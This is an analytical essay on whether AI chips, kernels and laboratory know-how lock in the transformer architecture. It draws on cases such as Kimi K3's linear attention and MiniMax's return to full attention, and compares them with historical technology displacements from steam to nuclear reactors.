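Etched has since dropped the bet. In June 2026, it reported in *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) that its first chips had come back from the factory and that it had more than $1 billion in customer contracts. A month later, it described its hardware as "architecture-agnostic" in a press release, which StorageNewsletter published as *Etched Raises $300M at a $10.3 Billion Valuation* (2026). The release lists Mamba, a state-space model, among the networks its machines were running. One of the two technologies it advertises is a shared memory pool, although Etched had argued in 2024 that memory was not the bottleneck. The first customer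 machine went into production in August at Jane Street, a trading firm and Etched investor, according to StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation*.

A chip that can run Mamba may still run it more slowly than a transformer, and a company raising money has an incentive to sound flexible. But Etched had more to gain from transformer lock-in than almost anyone, and it now markets its chips as protection in case transformers lose their dominance.

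Taalas, a Toronto startup, specialises much further. It builds the parameters of one trained model into the transistors, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026). This removes the largest item in the roofline table. Its first test chip ran Llama 3.1 8B, a model about 350 times smaller than Kimi K3. AMD (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had agreed to buy the company, subject to regulatory approval, and planned to combine the technology with its own GPUs.

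Building a chip around a single model may reduce architecture lock-in, even though it looks like the most extreme form of it. Taalas needs about two months to turn a model into silicon, according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026). A customer who expects to replace the chip with each new model isn't committing to an architecture for long. Lock-in depends on both how specialised a chip is and how many years it has to stay useful.

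### How long a new chip takes

Hooker wrote that a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and cited an estimate that such hardware pays off only if it is used for more than three years. In 2024, Etched put the cost at $50 million to $100 million. Designing a custom chip from scratch usually takes 18 months to two years, according to Tom's Hardware.

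The fastest recent large project is Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that OpenAI developed with Broadcom. OpenAI says that its own AI models helped and that the work took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months because they start from when the first team was hired in mid-2024. OpenAI expected only a limited number of working systems by the end of 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). On that schedule, the project will have taken about two and a half years from first hire to first systems.

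That delay explains much of the loop's strength. A company that started designing a chip in 2024 had to guess what models would look like in 2026 and for several years afterwards. When Jalapeño's team formed, no leading open-weight model of Kimi K3's size used linear attention. The safe guess is that future networks will still multiply large matrices, so chips tend to get better at that. A blog post published by SIGARCH, the computer architects' professional group, describes the same problem from the researcher's side, calling an idea that doesn't fit these chips "at best a high-risk long shot."

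AI may shorten the cycle. Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that its AI system had designed and checked an accelerator in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Kimi K3 designed a small chip for a tiny model that shares its architecture in a single 48-hour run. The first design runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, and the second exists only in simulation. Neither result shortens the months a factory needs to make, package and test advanced chips. But if design time keeps falling, chip companies will be able to wait longer before guessing which architectures to design for, and a new architecture could get its own hardware much sooner than Hooker's figures imply.

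### Reshaping the model to fit the chip

The best evidence against a strong hardware lottery is that researchers don't have to wait for new chips if they can adapt an idea to run well on existing ones.

Recurrence is the clearest example of chips shaping network design. Older recurrent networks had to process tokens in order because they passed their running summary of the text through a nonlinear function at every step. Linear attention can also be run as a recurrence, but its simplest form builds its memory by adding up one contribution from each token. The grouping of the additions doesn't change the sum, so a chip can add in pairs and combine a thousand contributions in ten rounds. Recurrence lost to the transformer in 2017 partly because its usual form ran poorly on GPUs, and it returned once researchers found a form that ran well on them.

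Moonshot took this route with K3. It tested its linear-attention software on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) and on another company's chips, so the new mixer did not need specialized hardware. It still required new software, including kernels, the low-level routines that carry out an operation on a particular chip.

Jalapeño gives some evidence in the same direction. OpenAI reports that engineers using its Codex coding tool got three open-weight models that were not in the original production plan running at high speed within two months. This doesn't yet show that the chip could handle a different mixer, because two of the models OpenAI used for its benchmarks, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, use attention in every layer. OpenAI also designed Jalapeño only for running models, so laboratories still have to train new architectures on GPUs or other chips first.

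Chips therefore favor large matrix multiplication much more than attention itself. Linear attention, state-space models and loops that repeat ordinary layers can all use the same circuits. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) finds that designers increasingly add features for attention, which gives it some extra advantage, but these chips remain good at matrix arithmetic in general. Designs that rely on small, irregular or sparse operations, as capsule networks did, are at a real disadvantage, and a full replacement for the transformer could well be one of them.

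The startup Extropic is planning a chip, the Z1, made of circuits called pbits, which flip randomly between 0 and 1 with a probability that the user can adjust. Each pbit connects to only 16 others. This sparse wiring is the source of the chip's energy savings, but it doesn't fit an ordinary neural network layer, in which every output may depend on thousands of inputs. Extropic had worked mainly on other kinds of models that suit random circuits, but in *Z1T* (September 2026) it turned to transformers because they account for so much of the demand for computing.

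Z1T is a family of transformer-like models that Extropic redesigned to suit the Z1 chip. Each output in a layer depends on four inputs, the parameters use four bits, and a variant of attention works on nearby tokens. The pbits' random flips average out to ordinary lists of numbers, and an FPGA on the same board does the operations that Z1 can't. Extropic varied the models' size and sparsity and found that they improved with scale along a curve similar to that of normal transformers. It estimates that the system would use less than a hundredth of the energy of an H100.

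That estimate is a long way from a working product. According to MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, the sparse models need about ten times as much computation to match GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The FPGA would use most of the system's energy, Extropic doesn't expect Z1 hardware until 2027, and the H100 is an old GPU to compare against. Extropic has at least shown that researchers can heavily adapt the transformer to unusual hardware and still get a language model that learns. But its reason for trying supports Hooker, because Extropic decided that it first had to run something close to a transformer on its radically different chip, even though it still expects the chip to produce its own kind of model one day.

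## How software and know-how raise the cost of switching

Chips built for matrix multiplication can run many kinds of mixer, but only if somebody writes fast software for each one. A laboratory that has trained ordinary transformers for years also has settings, tests and staff that suit them. Its switching cost is what it must spend or lose to move to another design. Two Chinese companies have described theirs in detail. MiniMax tried linear attention and went back to full attention, in which every token can draw on all earlier ones. Moonshot moved away from full attention with Kimi K3.

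### What a laboratory has to rebuild

| Asset | What it is for | What a new mixer requires |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | Running each operation close to the chip's full speed | New kernels for training, reading prompts and writing tokens |
| Serving systems | Sharing GPUs among users and reusing earlier work | New ways to store, reuse and undo the mixer's memory |
| Scaling recipes | Choosing a large model's settings from small trial runs | New trial runs at several sizes |
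| Reinforcement-learning systems | Training a model on its own scored answers | Close agreement between the software that writes answers and the software that trains on them |
| Evaluation habits | Noticing when a change has made the model worse | Tests for weaknesses that the old design didn't have |
| Trained staff | Spotting and fixing familiar problems quickly | Experience with the new design's failures |

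FlashAttention, now in its fourth version, is the best-known set of attention kernels. A simple program would write out a full table of weights, with a row and a column for every token. For a 100,000-token prompt, at two bytes per weight, the table takes about 20 gigabytes for each head in each layer. FlashAttention computes the weights in small tiles that fit in the chip's fastest memory and keeps only running totals, so it gets the same answer while moving much less data. Linear attention has no such table, so this work doesn't carry over to it.

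Scaling recipes are expensive because engineers have to train models to develop them. Moonshot tested its new mixer in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model released in October 2025, before using it in K3. The *Kimi Linear* paper describes comparison runs of 1.4 trillion tokens.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax's earlier MiniMax-01 models used full attention only in every eighth layer, according to Fichtl and colleagues. The other layers used Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers. Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, responded publicly in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* because so many people had asked why the company had "turned back the clock".

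Sun's main reason was the difficulty of evaluating hybrids. MiniMax's small hybrids had matched full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but a larger one was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning (combining several facts to reach an answer). The team built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but they still didn't know whether the test would predict performance at a larger scale or whether the hybrid had other undetected weaknesses.

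Finding out whether one model is better than another takes a great deal of compute. Under the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a score of 50 percent from one of 48 percent takes roughly 9,800 questions per model, and the model may have to write a long answer to a hard question. Results also depend on the training data and the optimizer (the method for adjusting parameters), so Sun warned that an experiment on last month's data might give the opposite result today.

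Software was the other obstacle. Linear attention should take less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but many existing kernels were limited by memory access, even during training. Linear attention was also much more sensitive to rounding, and MiniMax had run into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning on M1, the model before M2. Prefix caching and speculative decoding, two standard ways of making models cheaper or faster to serve, also needed new solutions. Sun thought all these problems looked solvable.

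M2 is therefore only partly a case of lock-in. If the hybrid really was worse at reasoning, MiniMax had a good reason to reject it whatever the state of its software. The finding also concerns one kind of linear attention. Lightning Attention fades old information at a rate that doesn't depend on the text, while K3's mixer adjusts the rate at each token. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), a reply from a researcher whose team was building hybrids, objected to the popular conclusion that MiniMax had shown that efficient attention was dead.

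MiniMax next changed a component of its model, previewing sparse attention for M3 in May 2026. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports the company's figures, which show the model reading the prompt 9.7 times faster and writing 15.6 times faster on a million-token text. MiniMax was evidently willing to change its kernels for a large enough gain, and it chose a method that doesn't compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory.

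### Writing new kernels for Kimi K3

K3's mixer, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), replaces each head's growing cache with a 128 × 128 grid of numbers, called its state, which changes with every token. Computed directly, a million-token prompt takes a million small steps in a row, which are poorly suited to a GPU's matrix units. On an H100, those units reach about 990 trillion FLOP per second and the general-purpose circuits about 67 trillion, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

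Moonshot responded with FlashKDA, a set of kernels by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026). It processes tokens in groups of 16, which turns most of the work within each group into matrix multiplication and reduces a million steps to 62,500. One kernel prepares all the groups in parallel, and a second carries the state from group to group. Using two kernels made the whole operation at least 15 percent faster than a single-kernel prototype.

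Moonshot also changed the network's mathematics to suit the kernel. KDA fades old information by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1 at each token, and the fast method has to divide by the product of these numbers. In Kimi Linear the numbers could come arbitrarily close to zero, so the division could produce a result too large for the chip's 16-bit format. K3 never lets them fall below e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. The worst case over 16 tokens is then a division by e⁻⁸⁰, which gives about 5.5 × 10³⁴, within the format's limit of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Over 32 tokens the worst case would be around 10⁶⁹, which exceeds that limit.

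Later kernels for reading prompts were much faster still. Aesop Academy (2026) reports the FlashKDA speeds from Moonshot's repository. The other speeds come from *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), which tested a kernel written by a team of AI agents.

| Kernel | Speed-up | Compared with | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashKDA, April 2026 | 1.72 to 2.22 times | Flash Linear Attention, an open-source library | H20 |
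| KDA², three versions | 2.85 to 3.02 times | FlashKDA | B300 |
| AI agent team's kernel, October 2026 | 3.54 times | FlashKDA | B300 |

The first row can't be multiplied by the others because the chips differ, but a 3.5-fold gain over FlashKDA on one chip means that the first fast version was far from the limit. A laboratory that compared KDA with full attention on speed alone in the spring of 2026 would have underrated KDA.

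Moonshot did not publish its kernels for training or for generating tokens, so other companies had to fill the gaps. Nvidia wrote a token-generation kernel for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving system. AMD's *Pure KDA 300M on Primus* reports that a small KDA model trained on AMD chips came within 0.71 percent of the reference version's final loss (a measure of prediction error). By November 2026, *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) described optimised Nvidia kernels for Mamba-2, KDA and several related mixers.

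Some of the work on K3 was not specific to its new mixer. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) lists 15 rounds of optimisation in SGLang, another open-source serving system, which raised its speed for a single user from 44.3 to 112.5 tokens per second. The two rounds devoted purely to KDA added only about 5 of those 68 extra tokens per second. The largest group of improvements added 27.6 by speeding up communication between GPUs, which a model of K3's size would need with any mixer.

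### Reusing a memory that overwrites itself

Coding agents resend their whole conversation at every step, so they depend heavily on prefix caching, which reuses the work already done on the earlier part. In codepointer's example of a typical request, with 400,000 tokens of earlier conversation and 4,000 new ones, the server processes 101 times as many tokens without the cache. At Kimi's prices of $0.30 per million cached tokens and $3.00 per million uncached ones, the input costs about 13 cents with the cache and $1.21 without it.

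With full attention, the server can easily reuse the stored keys and values for whatever earlier text a new request shares. A KDA layer keeps a single state that every token overwrites, and the server can't recover an earlier state from a later one, so it needs a copy saved at exactly the right point in the text. LMSYS puts one copy at about 54 megabytes on each GPU when eight GPUs share the model, compared with 27 kilobytes for one token in K3's 24 attention layers. A copy takes as much space as about 2,000 tokens, so saving one at every token would use far more memory than the attention cache that KDA was meant to shrink.

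Moonshot and the vLLM developers chose to save only some copies. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes saving a copy at the end of each prompt, where the next request usually resumes, and optionally at fixed intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. The system also saves a copy when it sees the same shared text a second time. For the 400,000-token conversation, the twelve interval copies take about 0.65 gigabytes per GPU, compared with 10.8 gigabytes for the attention layers. If all 93 layers used K3's form of full attention, the cache would take about 42 gigabytes.

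The solution required changes to the core of vLLM. Previously, vLLM could reuse a saved state only at the edge of a memory block several thousand tokens long, so a request could fail to reuse the state saved from another request even when their prompts were almost identical (vLLM 2026). The new version looks for matches in much smaller steps. *Kimi Linear* had said that its components would need no changes to caching or scheduling interfaces. That may be true for getting a model to run, but serving long conversations cheaply required a redesign, and vLLM still left prefix caching off by default for K3 at launch.

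Speculative decoding had a similar problem. A small model proposes several tokens, the large model checks them together, and the server discards everything after the first wrong one. Discarding attention entries is simple, but KDA has already mixed the wrong tokens into its state. Instead of saving a full copy of the state after every proposed token, SGLang's developers now store the much smaller inputs and replay the accepted ones, which cuts memory from 512 kilobytes to 16 for each head. An early version recalculated one value with a slightly different formula, so the state drifted from its true value while the outputs looked correct.

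Reinforcement learning can have the same kind of error, because one program generates the answers and another trains on them. LMSYS found that the gap between the two programs' probabilities stayed small and flat throughout a 12-hour run on K3. The model's score on a 30-problem mathematics test rose from 13 to 23. The demonstration was short, but it covered the stage of training where MiniMax had its precision problems.

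Much of this work only has to be done once. vLLM's new cache also works for other hybrids of the same type, and two more hybrids with KDA have since appeared. Ling-3.0-flash uses KDA in 35 of its 42 layers, according to LMSYS (2026), and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses Moonshot's ratio of three KDA layers to one full-attention layer. Increasing returns long favored only full attention, but they now help KDA too.

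The first adopter needed unusual connections. Engineers from Moonshot, Nvidia, AMD and Inferact, a company that develops vLLM, worked on K3 before its parameters were public, and Moonshot had worked with the vLLM community since at least 2024. Preparation seems to matter as much as the size of the change. SemiAnalysis found K3 easier to get running than DeepSeek V4, which uses sparse attention, because K3 came with better documentation and ready-made software.

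### When AI writes the software

Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. Kernel writing suits AI systems because a program can check a kernel's output against a slow reference version and time it. Moonshot trained K3 on such tasks and penalised tricks such as lowering the numerical precision. The agent team behind the fastest kernel in the table had no web access, but it could read FlashKDA, FlashAttention-4 and other human-written code. Writing kernels for a mixer might be harder without good existing ones to study.

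AI systems that make software cheaper to write can also improve the incumbent architecture, so they don't automatically weaken lock-in. Moonshot's kernel tests for K3 included both an attention kernel and a KDA kernel. MiniMax reports that a version of M2.7, which keeps full attention, spent more than 100 rounds improving a programming scaffold (the software that supplies a model with tools and tasks) and raised its performance by 30 percent (SemiAnalysis).

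Suppose a new mixer gives the same improvement as six months of ordinary progress and takes four months to adopt, during which the team improves nothing else. Switching puts the laboratory two months ahead. If AI doubles the pace of ordinary progress, the same improvement equals only three months of it, so a four-month switch leaves the laboratory a month behind. If AI also halves the time to switch, switching puts the laboratory ahead again. Lock-in weakens only if AI speeds up switching more than it speeds up work on the existing design.

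METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. The estimate makes the doubling in the example plausible for at least one laboratory, but it doesn't show which design benefits, since Anthropic hasn't published its architectures.

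Using AI systems to tune kernels probably helps newer mixers more than attention. Engineers have tuned attention kernels for years, and no kernel can exceed the chip's peak speed, so a newer mixer should have more room to improve. The rapid gains for KDA fit this, but nobody has published a test that gives AI systems equal time to tune kernels for both mixers and compares the speed-ups.

Evaluation is different because no reference answer exists for whether a hybrid has a hidden weakness in reasoning. Sun's account suggests that finding one takes large training runs as well as good engineers. If software made up half the cost of switching and experiments the other half, a tenfold cut in the software cost would lower the total by only 45 percent. AI may also help researchers design better experiments, but they still have to pay for the compute.

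## How dominant technologies were displaced in the past

High switching costs slow a change of technology, but a large enough advantage can outweigh them, and past cases give some idea of how large it has to be. In three of the five cases below, a challenger took over. In one it took only part of the field, and in one the incumbent has led for about fifty years. The cases can be compared on the size of the challenger's advantage, where people first adopted it, the years from its first working version to majority use, and which earlier investments stayed useful.

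### Recurrent networks and transformers

The transformer's own rise is the closest precedent. It displaced the LSTM (long short-term memory) as the main network for language. The LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, uses learned gates to control what its running summary of the input keeps and forgets. The transformer was first used for machine translation in 2017. OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT, both transformers, followed in 2018, and by about 2020 nearly all new leading language models were transformers.

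When transformers replaced LSTMs, laboratories could keep using most of what they had. The same GPUs, text collections, basic training method and attention mechanism worked for both designs. Laboratories mainly lost software written for LSTMs and experience in tuning them.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured the size of the transformer's advantage in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Other researchers had estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could not find gains of that size in small models. When they changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, such as the position encoding or the method for adjusting parameters, most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements they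 tested, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, together came to a factor of 7.9.

They then trained both designs at many sizes to see whether the gap depended on scale. The transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Every model learned from the same collection of web text with the same tokenizer, and the team tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each design. Some prediction error is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. The team put this minimum loss at 1.9 and fitted a curve to the rest:

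$$L-1.9=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute in FLOP, and *A* is a constant. The exponent α measures how fast the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer gained more from each increase in compute.

| Point of comparison | Compute the LSTM needs, as a multiple of the transformer's |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the minimum) | 7.9 |
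| Loss of 4.4 (2.5 above the minimum) | 29 |
| Typical compute in 2017 | About 77 |
| Typical compute in 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | About 1,300 |

The gap widens because the two exponents differ. To match a transformer, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore makes the gap about 2.4 times wider. The last row combines a factor of 352 for changing the architecture with a factor of 3.7 for a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which developers adopted after 2022.

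The direction of this result is much more certain than the numbers in the lower half of the table. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, so the figures for 2017 and 2023 are extrapolated far beyond anything the team trained. The 2017 figure is close to an earlier estimate of 60. But the team's estimate that all the gains up to 2023 amount to a factor of 3,360 could fall to 485 or rise to 35,860 if the difference between the exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger.

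The LSTM may also have done worse than it could have. The team found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers had spent years learning to scale transformers. The LSTM learned from links between tokens up to 32 steps apart, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of each passage. The team also left out later versions of the LSTM. The study is therefore good evidence that the recurrent networks of 2017 scaled worse than transformers, but weak evidence about newer recurrent mixers such as linear attention. The comparison counts only arithmetic and leaves out the time GPUs lose when they process tokens in order, so the practical gap in 2017 was probably larger.

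Later improvements to the transformer were small by comparison. When the team undid four of them at once, including rotary position encoding, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute. The team estimates that the switch from LSTM to transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gains up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale where every doubling counts equally. On this evidence, a change of architecture, though rare, can matter far more than years of component changes.

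### Judging a challenger by small experiments

Researchers usually test a new architecture on small models because these need less compute. If an advantage grows with scale, a small test can lead them to reject a design that would perform better at full size.

Suppose a new mixer has an exponent of 0.100 against the transformer's 0.093, and that at 10¹⁷ FLOP it needs twice as much compute as the transformer to reach the same loss. Its compute requirement relative to the transformer's would fall by a factor of about 1.19 with each tenfold increase in compute. The two designs would need equal compute at about 10²¹ FLOP, and at 10²⁵ FLOP the new mixer would need only half as much as the transformer. A laboratory that stopped testing at 10¹⁷ FLOP would miss the chance to halve the compute for its most expensive models.

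The difference in exponents in this example, 0.007, would be easy to miss. Gundlach and colleagues treated a difference of 0.004 between their modern transformer and their imitation of an early one as negligible. Published exponents for ordinary transformers range from about 0.09 to 0.15, partly because researchers used different data and tokenizers. We could therefore learn almost nothing by comparing a challenger's exponent with one from another paper.

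Testing a new part by swapping it into an existing design can also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from individual parts separately. Multiplied together, those gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Similarly, engineers have spent nine years fitting the other parts of the transformer block to attention, so a new mixer's first results in that block could understate how well it would work in a block designed for it.

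Small tests can also make a challenger look better than it is. MiniMax found a weakness in its hybrids that showed up only at a larger size. Training a design at several sizes helps with the first problem, since it shows how performance changes with size. It helps with MiniMax's problem only if someone tests for the right weakness. In both cases the largest runs are the most informative, so the laboratories with the most compute are likely to find out first whether a challenger works. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute would make such designs harder to discover as well as harder to use.

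### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Image recognition went through a similar contest with a less decisive result. From 2012 the standard image network was convolutional. It slides small filters across the picture, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) dropped most of these assumptions in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*. They cut each image into square patches, treated the patches as tokens and fed them to an almost ordinary transformer.

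With 1.3 million training images, the vision transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With about 300 million images from a private Google collection, it overtook them and needed a quarter to half as much compute to reach the same performance. Hybrids that combined convolution with attention did slightly better than pure transformers on small compute budgets, but this advantage disappeared in larger models. The vision transformer therefore first gained ground at a handful of organisations with huge image collections, where the convolutional network's built-in assumptions were least useful.

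Convolutional networks then caught up. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) retrained a 2015 convolutional network with the newer methods used for vision transformers. Its accuracy on the standard ImageNet test rose from 76.1 to 78.8 percent with no change to the architecture. They then borrowed design choices from transformers, without adding attention, and reached about 82 percent, against 81.3 percent for a comparable transformer. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) found that convolutional networks trained on about four billion images matched vision transformers trained with similar compute.

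Part of the transformer's apparent lead came from better training methods, which worked for both designs. A comparison can overstate a challenger's advantage if researchers train the challenger with the newest methods and the incumbent with old ones. This is the opposite of the risk in the LSTM study. Transformers still became the usual choice for large general-purpose vision models, including the parts of chatbots that process images. Convolutional networks stayed common in smaller and faster systems, so any date for majority use depends on which models one counts.

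### Vector supercomputers and clusters

Changes in supercomputer design are easier to date because researchers have published the TOP500, a ranking of the 500 fastest machines, twice a year since 1993. In the 1970s and 1980s the leading design was the vector computer, which applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers. *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 2005) puts its original speed advantage over conventional machines at a factor of ten or more.

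Vector machines made up 60 to 70 percent of the list in 1993. By the end of 1994 their share had fallen to 40 percent, and machines that linked many separate processors had overtaken them. According to *The marketplace for high performance computers* (1999), an earlier analysis by the same team, the new machines won because they gave more performance for the money. They used ordinary microprocessors, which became cheaper as factories mass-produced them for other markets.

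Clusters, which are groups of standard PCs or workstations joined by a network, then displaced those machines. A NASA team built an influential early cluster of PCs in 1994. Universities mostly treated clusters as research projects for the rest of the decade, and only seven were on the TOP500 in November 1999. Five years later there were 294, or 59 percent of the list. Clusters therefore reached a majority of the list about ten years after NASA built its PC cluster, and most of the growth took place in the last five.

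Strohmaier and colleagues estimated that clusters delivered roughly ten times as much performance for the same price. Companies began to buy clusters as soon as they had programs that needed little communication between processors, which was the clusters' weak point. Clusters also drew on a much larger industry. The number of machines on the list with Intel processors rose from 6 in November 2000 to 318 four years later. More than 60 percent of the machines ran Linux.

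Programs written for vector processors were seldom well suited to machines with many separate processors, so programmers had to rewrite libraries and applications. In 2005 most users still considered the programming tools for parallel machines inadequate. Buyers accepted both problems for a tenfold saving. Among the five cases, this is the clearest evidence that a large cost advantage can outweigh both rewriting software and using worse tools.

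Vector computers also remained better for some work. In 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator, a vector machine that cost about $500 million, became the world's fastest computer and ran many scientific programs with unusual efficiency. Tech Monitor counted 21 vector machines on the November 2004 Top500 list, and the Earth Simulator had more computing power than the other 20 combined. Its success did not revive the design, because the market for such specialised computers was too small to pay for their development.

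### Steam and electric power in factories

Electricity took much longer to displace steam. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. The whole production line ran together, and builders stacked the floors around the engine, as History News Network explains in its summary of David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric lighting was available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity had made businesses more efficient.

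According to Devine (1983), steam engines supplied about 80 percent of the power for driving machinery in American factories around 1900. By 1920, about 35 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electricity had overtaken steam and supplied most of the power. In 1929 it supplied about 78 percent.

Much of the delay came from how factories used electric motors. An owner could replace the steam engine with one large motor and keep the shafts, belts and building. This was cheap, but the gain was modest. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order the work required, stop one without stopping the rest, and use lighter single-storey buildings. Getting this larger gain usually required a new factory. David argued that owners were slow to replace serviceable plants, and that electrification went faster in growing industries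 that were building new plants anyway.

American productivity figures fit this account. For about thirty years, manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5 percent a year faster, a gain of over 60 percent in a decade. Assembly lines and other changes in management arrived in the same period, so electric motors do not explain the whole increase. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the longer version of his essay, David used the comparison with electrification to explain why computers had not yet visibly raised productivity.

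Linear attention in Kimi K3 resembles the electric motor that replaced a factory's steam engine, because it changed one part and left the surrounding blocks and the token-by-token output as they were. If a new kind of network shows its benefits only after developers redesign the chips, serving software and products, its early results could look as unimpressive as electric power did in 1900. The comparison is weaker on timing, because factories lasted for decades, while laboratories train new models every few months.

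### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is the case where lock-in held. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool its fuel and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use gas, graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

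*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes the success of light water reactors to the US Navy's early adoption and heavy development of the design for submarines. By the time electricity companies were choosing designs, light water had a long lead in engineering experience. This is close to Arthur's model, in which a few early adopters can decide the outcome. The Navy's needs, such as fitting a reactor inside a submarine, also differed from those of later customers.

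Light-water reactors have kept their lead. *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors*, from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, lists 417 operating reactors, of which 350 are light-water reactors with 90 percent of total capacity. In December 2025, light-water reactors made up 57 of the 62 reactors in the IAEA's *Under Construction Reactors*. The pressurized version has been the most common type since the 1970s and is still growing in number, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). Other designs are still tried occasionally. The World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* includes a 600-megawatt gas-cooled unit in China among its most recent construction starts, with work beginning on November 6, 2026.

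Several features make reactors harder to displace than neural networks. A power company can't replace a tenth of a reactor with a rival design, the way Moonshot could replace some of a model's layers. Reactors also last a long time. In August 2026 their average age was 33 years, and 46 had run for more than 50. Experience with a design also matters. A pressurized-water reactor that started up in China in 2025 took 62 months to build, and the World Nuclear Association links such speed to building standard designs in series. A heavy-water reactor in India took 163 months, although differences between the two countries could explain much of the gap.

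It is less certain that light water is worse. Cowan's abstract describes it as "considered inferior to other technologies", but no rival received as much development, so nobody knows what a mature alternative would cost. Britain built gas-cooled reactors on a large scale, then chose pressurized light-water reactors for Sizewell B, which opened in 1995, and for Hinkley Point C. This looks more like second-degree path dependence, where another path might have been better, than a known mistake that power companies refuse to correct.

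### What five cases can support

| Case | Challenger's advantage | First foothold | Years from first working version to majority use | Earlier investments that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 8 to 29 times less compute in small experiments, probably far more at scale | Machine translation | About 3 | GPUs, text collections, basic training method, attention |
| Convolutional networks to vision transformers | 2 to 4 times less compute, given very large image collections | Organisations with huge image collections | No clear date | GPUs, image collections; convolutional networks also survived |
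| Vector machines to clusters | About 10 times more performance for the money | Universities | About 10 | PC processors and Linux, but little vector software |
| Steam to electric power | Modest until owners redesigned factories | Growing industries with new plants | About 35 | Shafts, belts and buildings at first, fewer of them later |
| Light water to other reactors | Disputed | Gas-cooled reactors in Britain | Never | Not applicable |

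The table can't supply a base rate, meaning the share of dominant technologies that a rival eventually displaces. The cases are not a random sample. Historians write about displacements because something happened, and about light-water reactors because they became a famous example of lock-in, but dominant designs that nobody seriously challenged rarely get a study of their own. There are also too few cases. Rivals displaced the dominant technology in four of the five if the vision case counts, and in three if it doesn't. Even in a random sample, four out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36 to 96 percent, and three out of five with about 22 to 88 percent.

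A forecast also needs a yearly rate of displacement. Light-water reactors have led for about fifty years, while vector machines lost their majority within twenty years of their introduction, but a simple tally counts each as one case. A proper estimate would list every dominant technology in a set of industries and how many years each one lasted. Anderson and Tushman came closer to this by following whole industries over time, but they covered only three.

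The cases suggest that displacement is faster when buyers replace the product often. Laboratories train new models within months, while a factory or reactor lasts for decades. Supercomputers fall in between. The performance needed to enter the TOP500 grew about 1.9-fold each year, so a machine twice as fast as the slowest on the list would drop off in little more than a year. But in the fast cases, the new technology also had large advantages and let buyers keep much of their equipment, and five cases are too few to separate these causes.

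A challenger's first results can be a poor guide to its eventual advantage. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute, the vision transformer performed worse than convolutional networks until it was trained on enough images, and electric motors brought their largest gains only after owners had rebuilt their factories around them.

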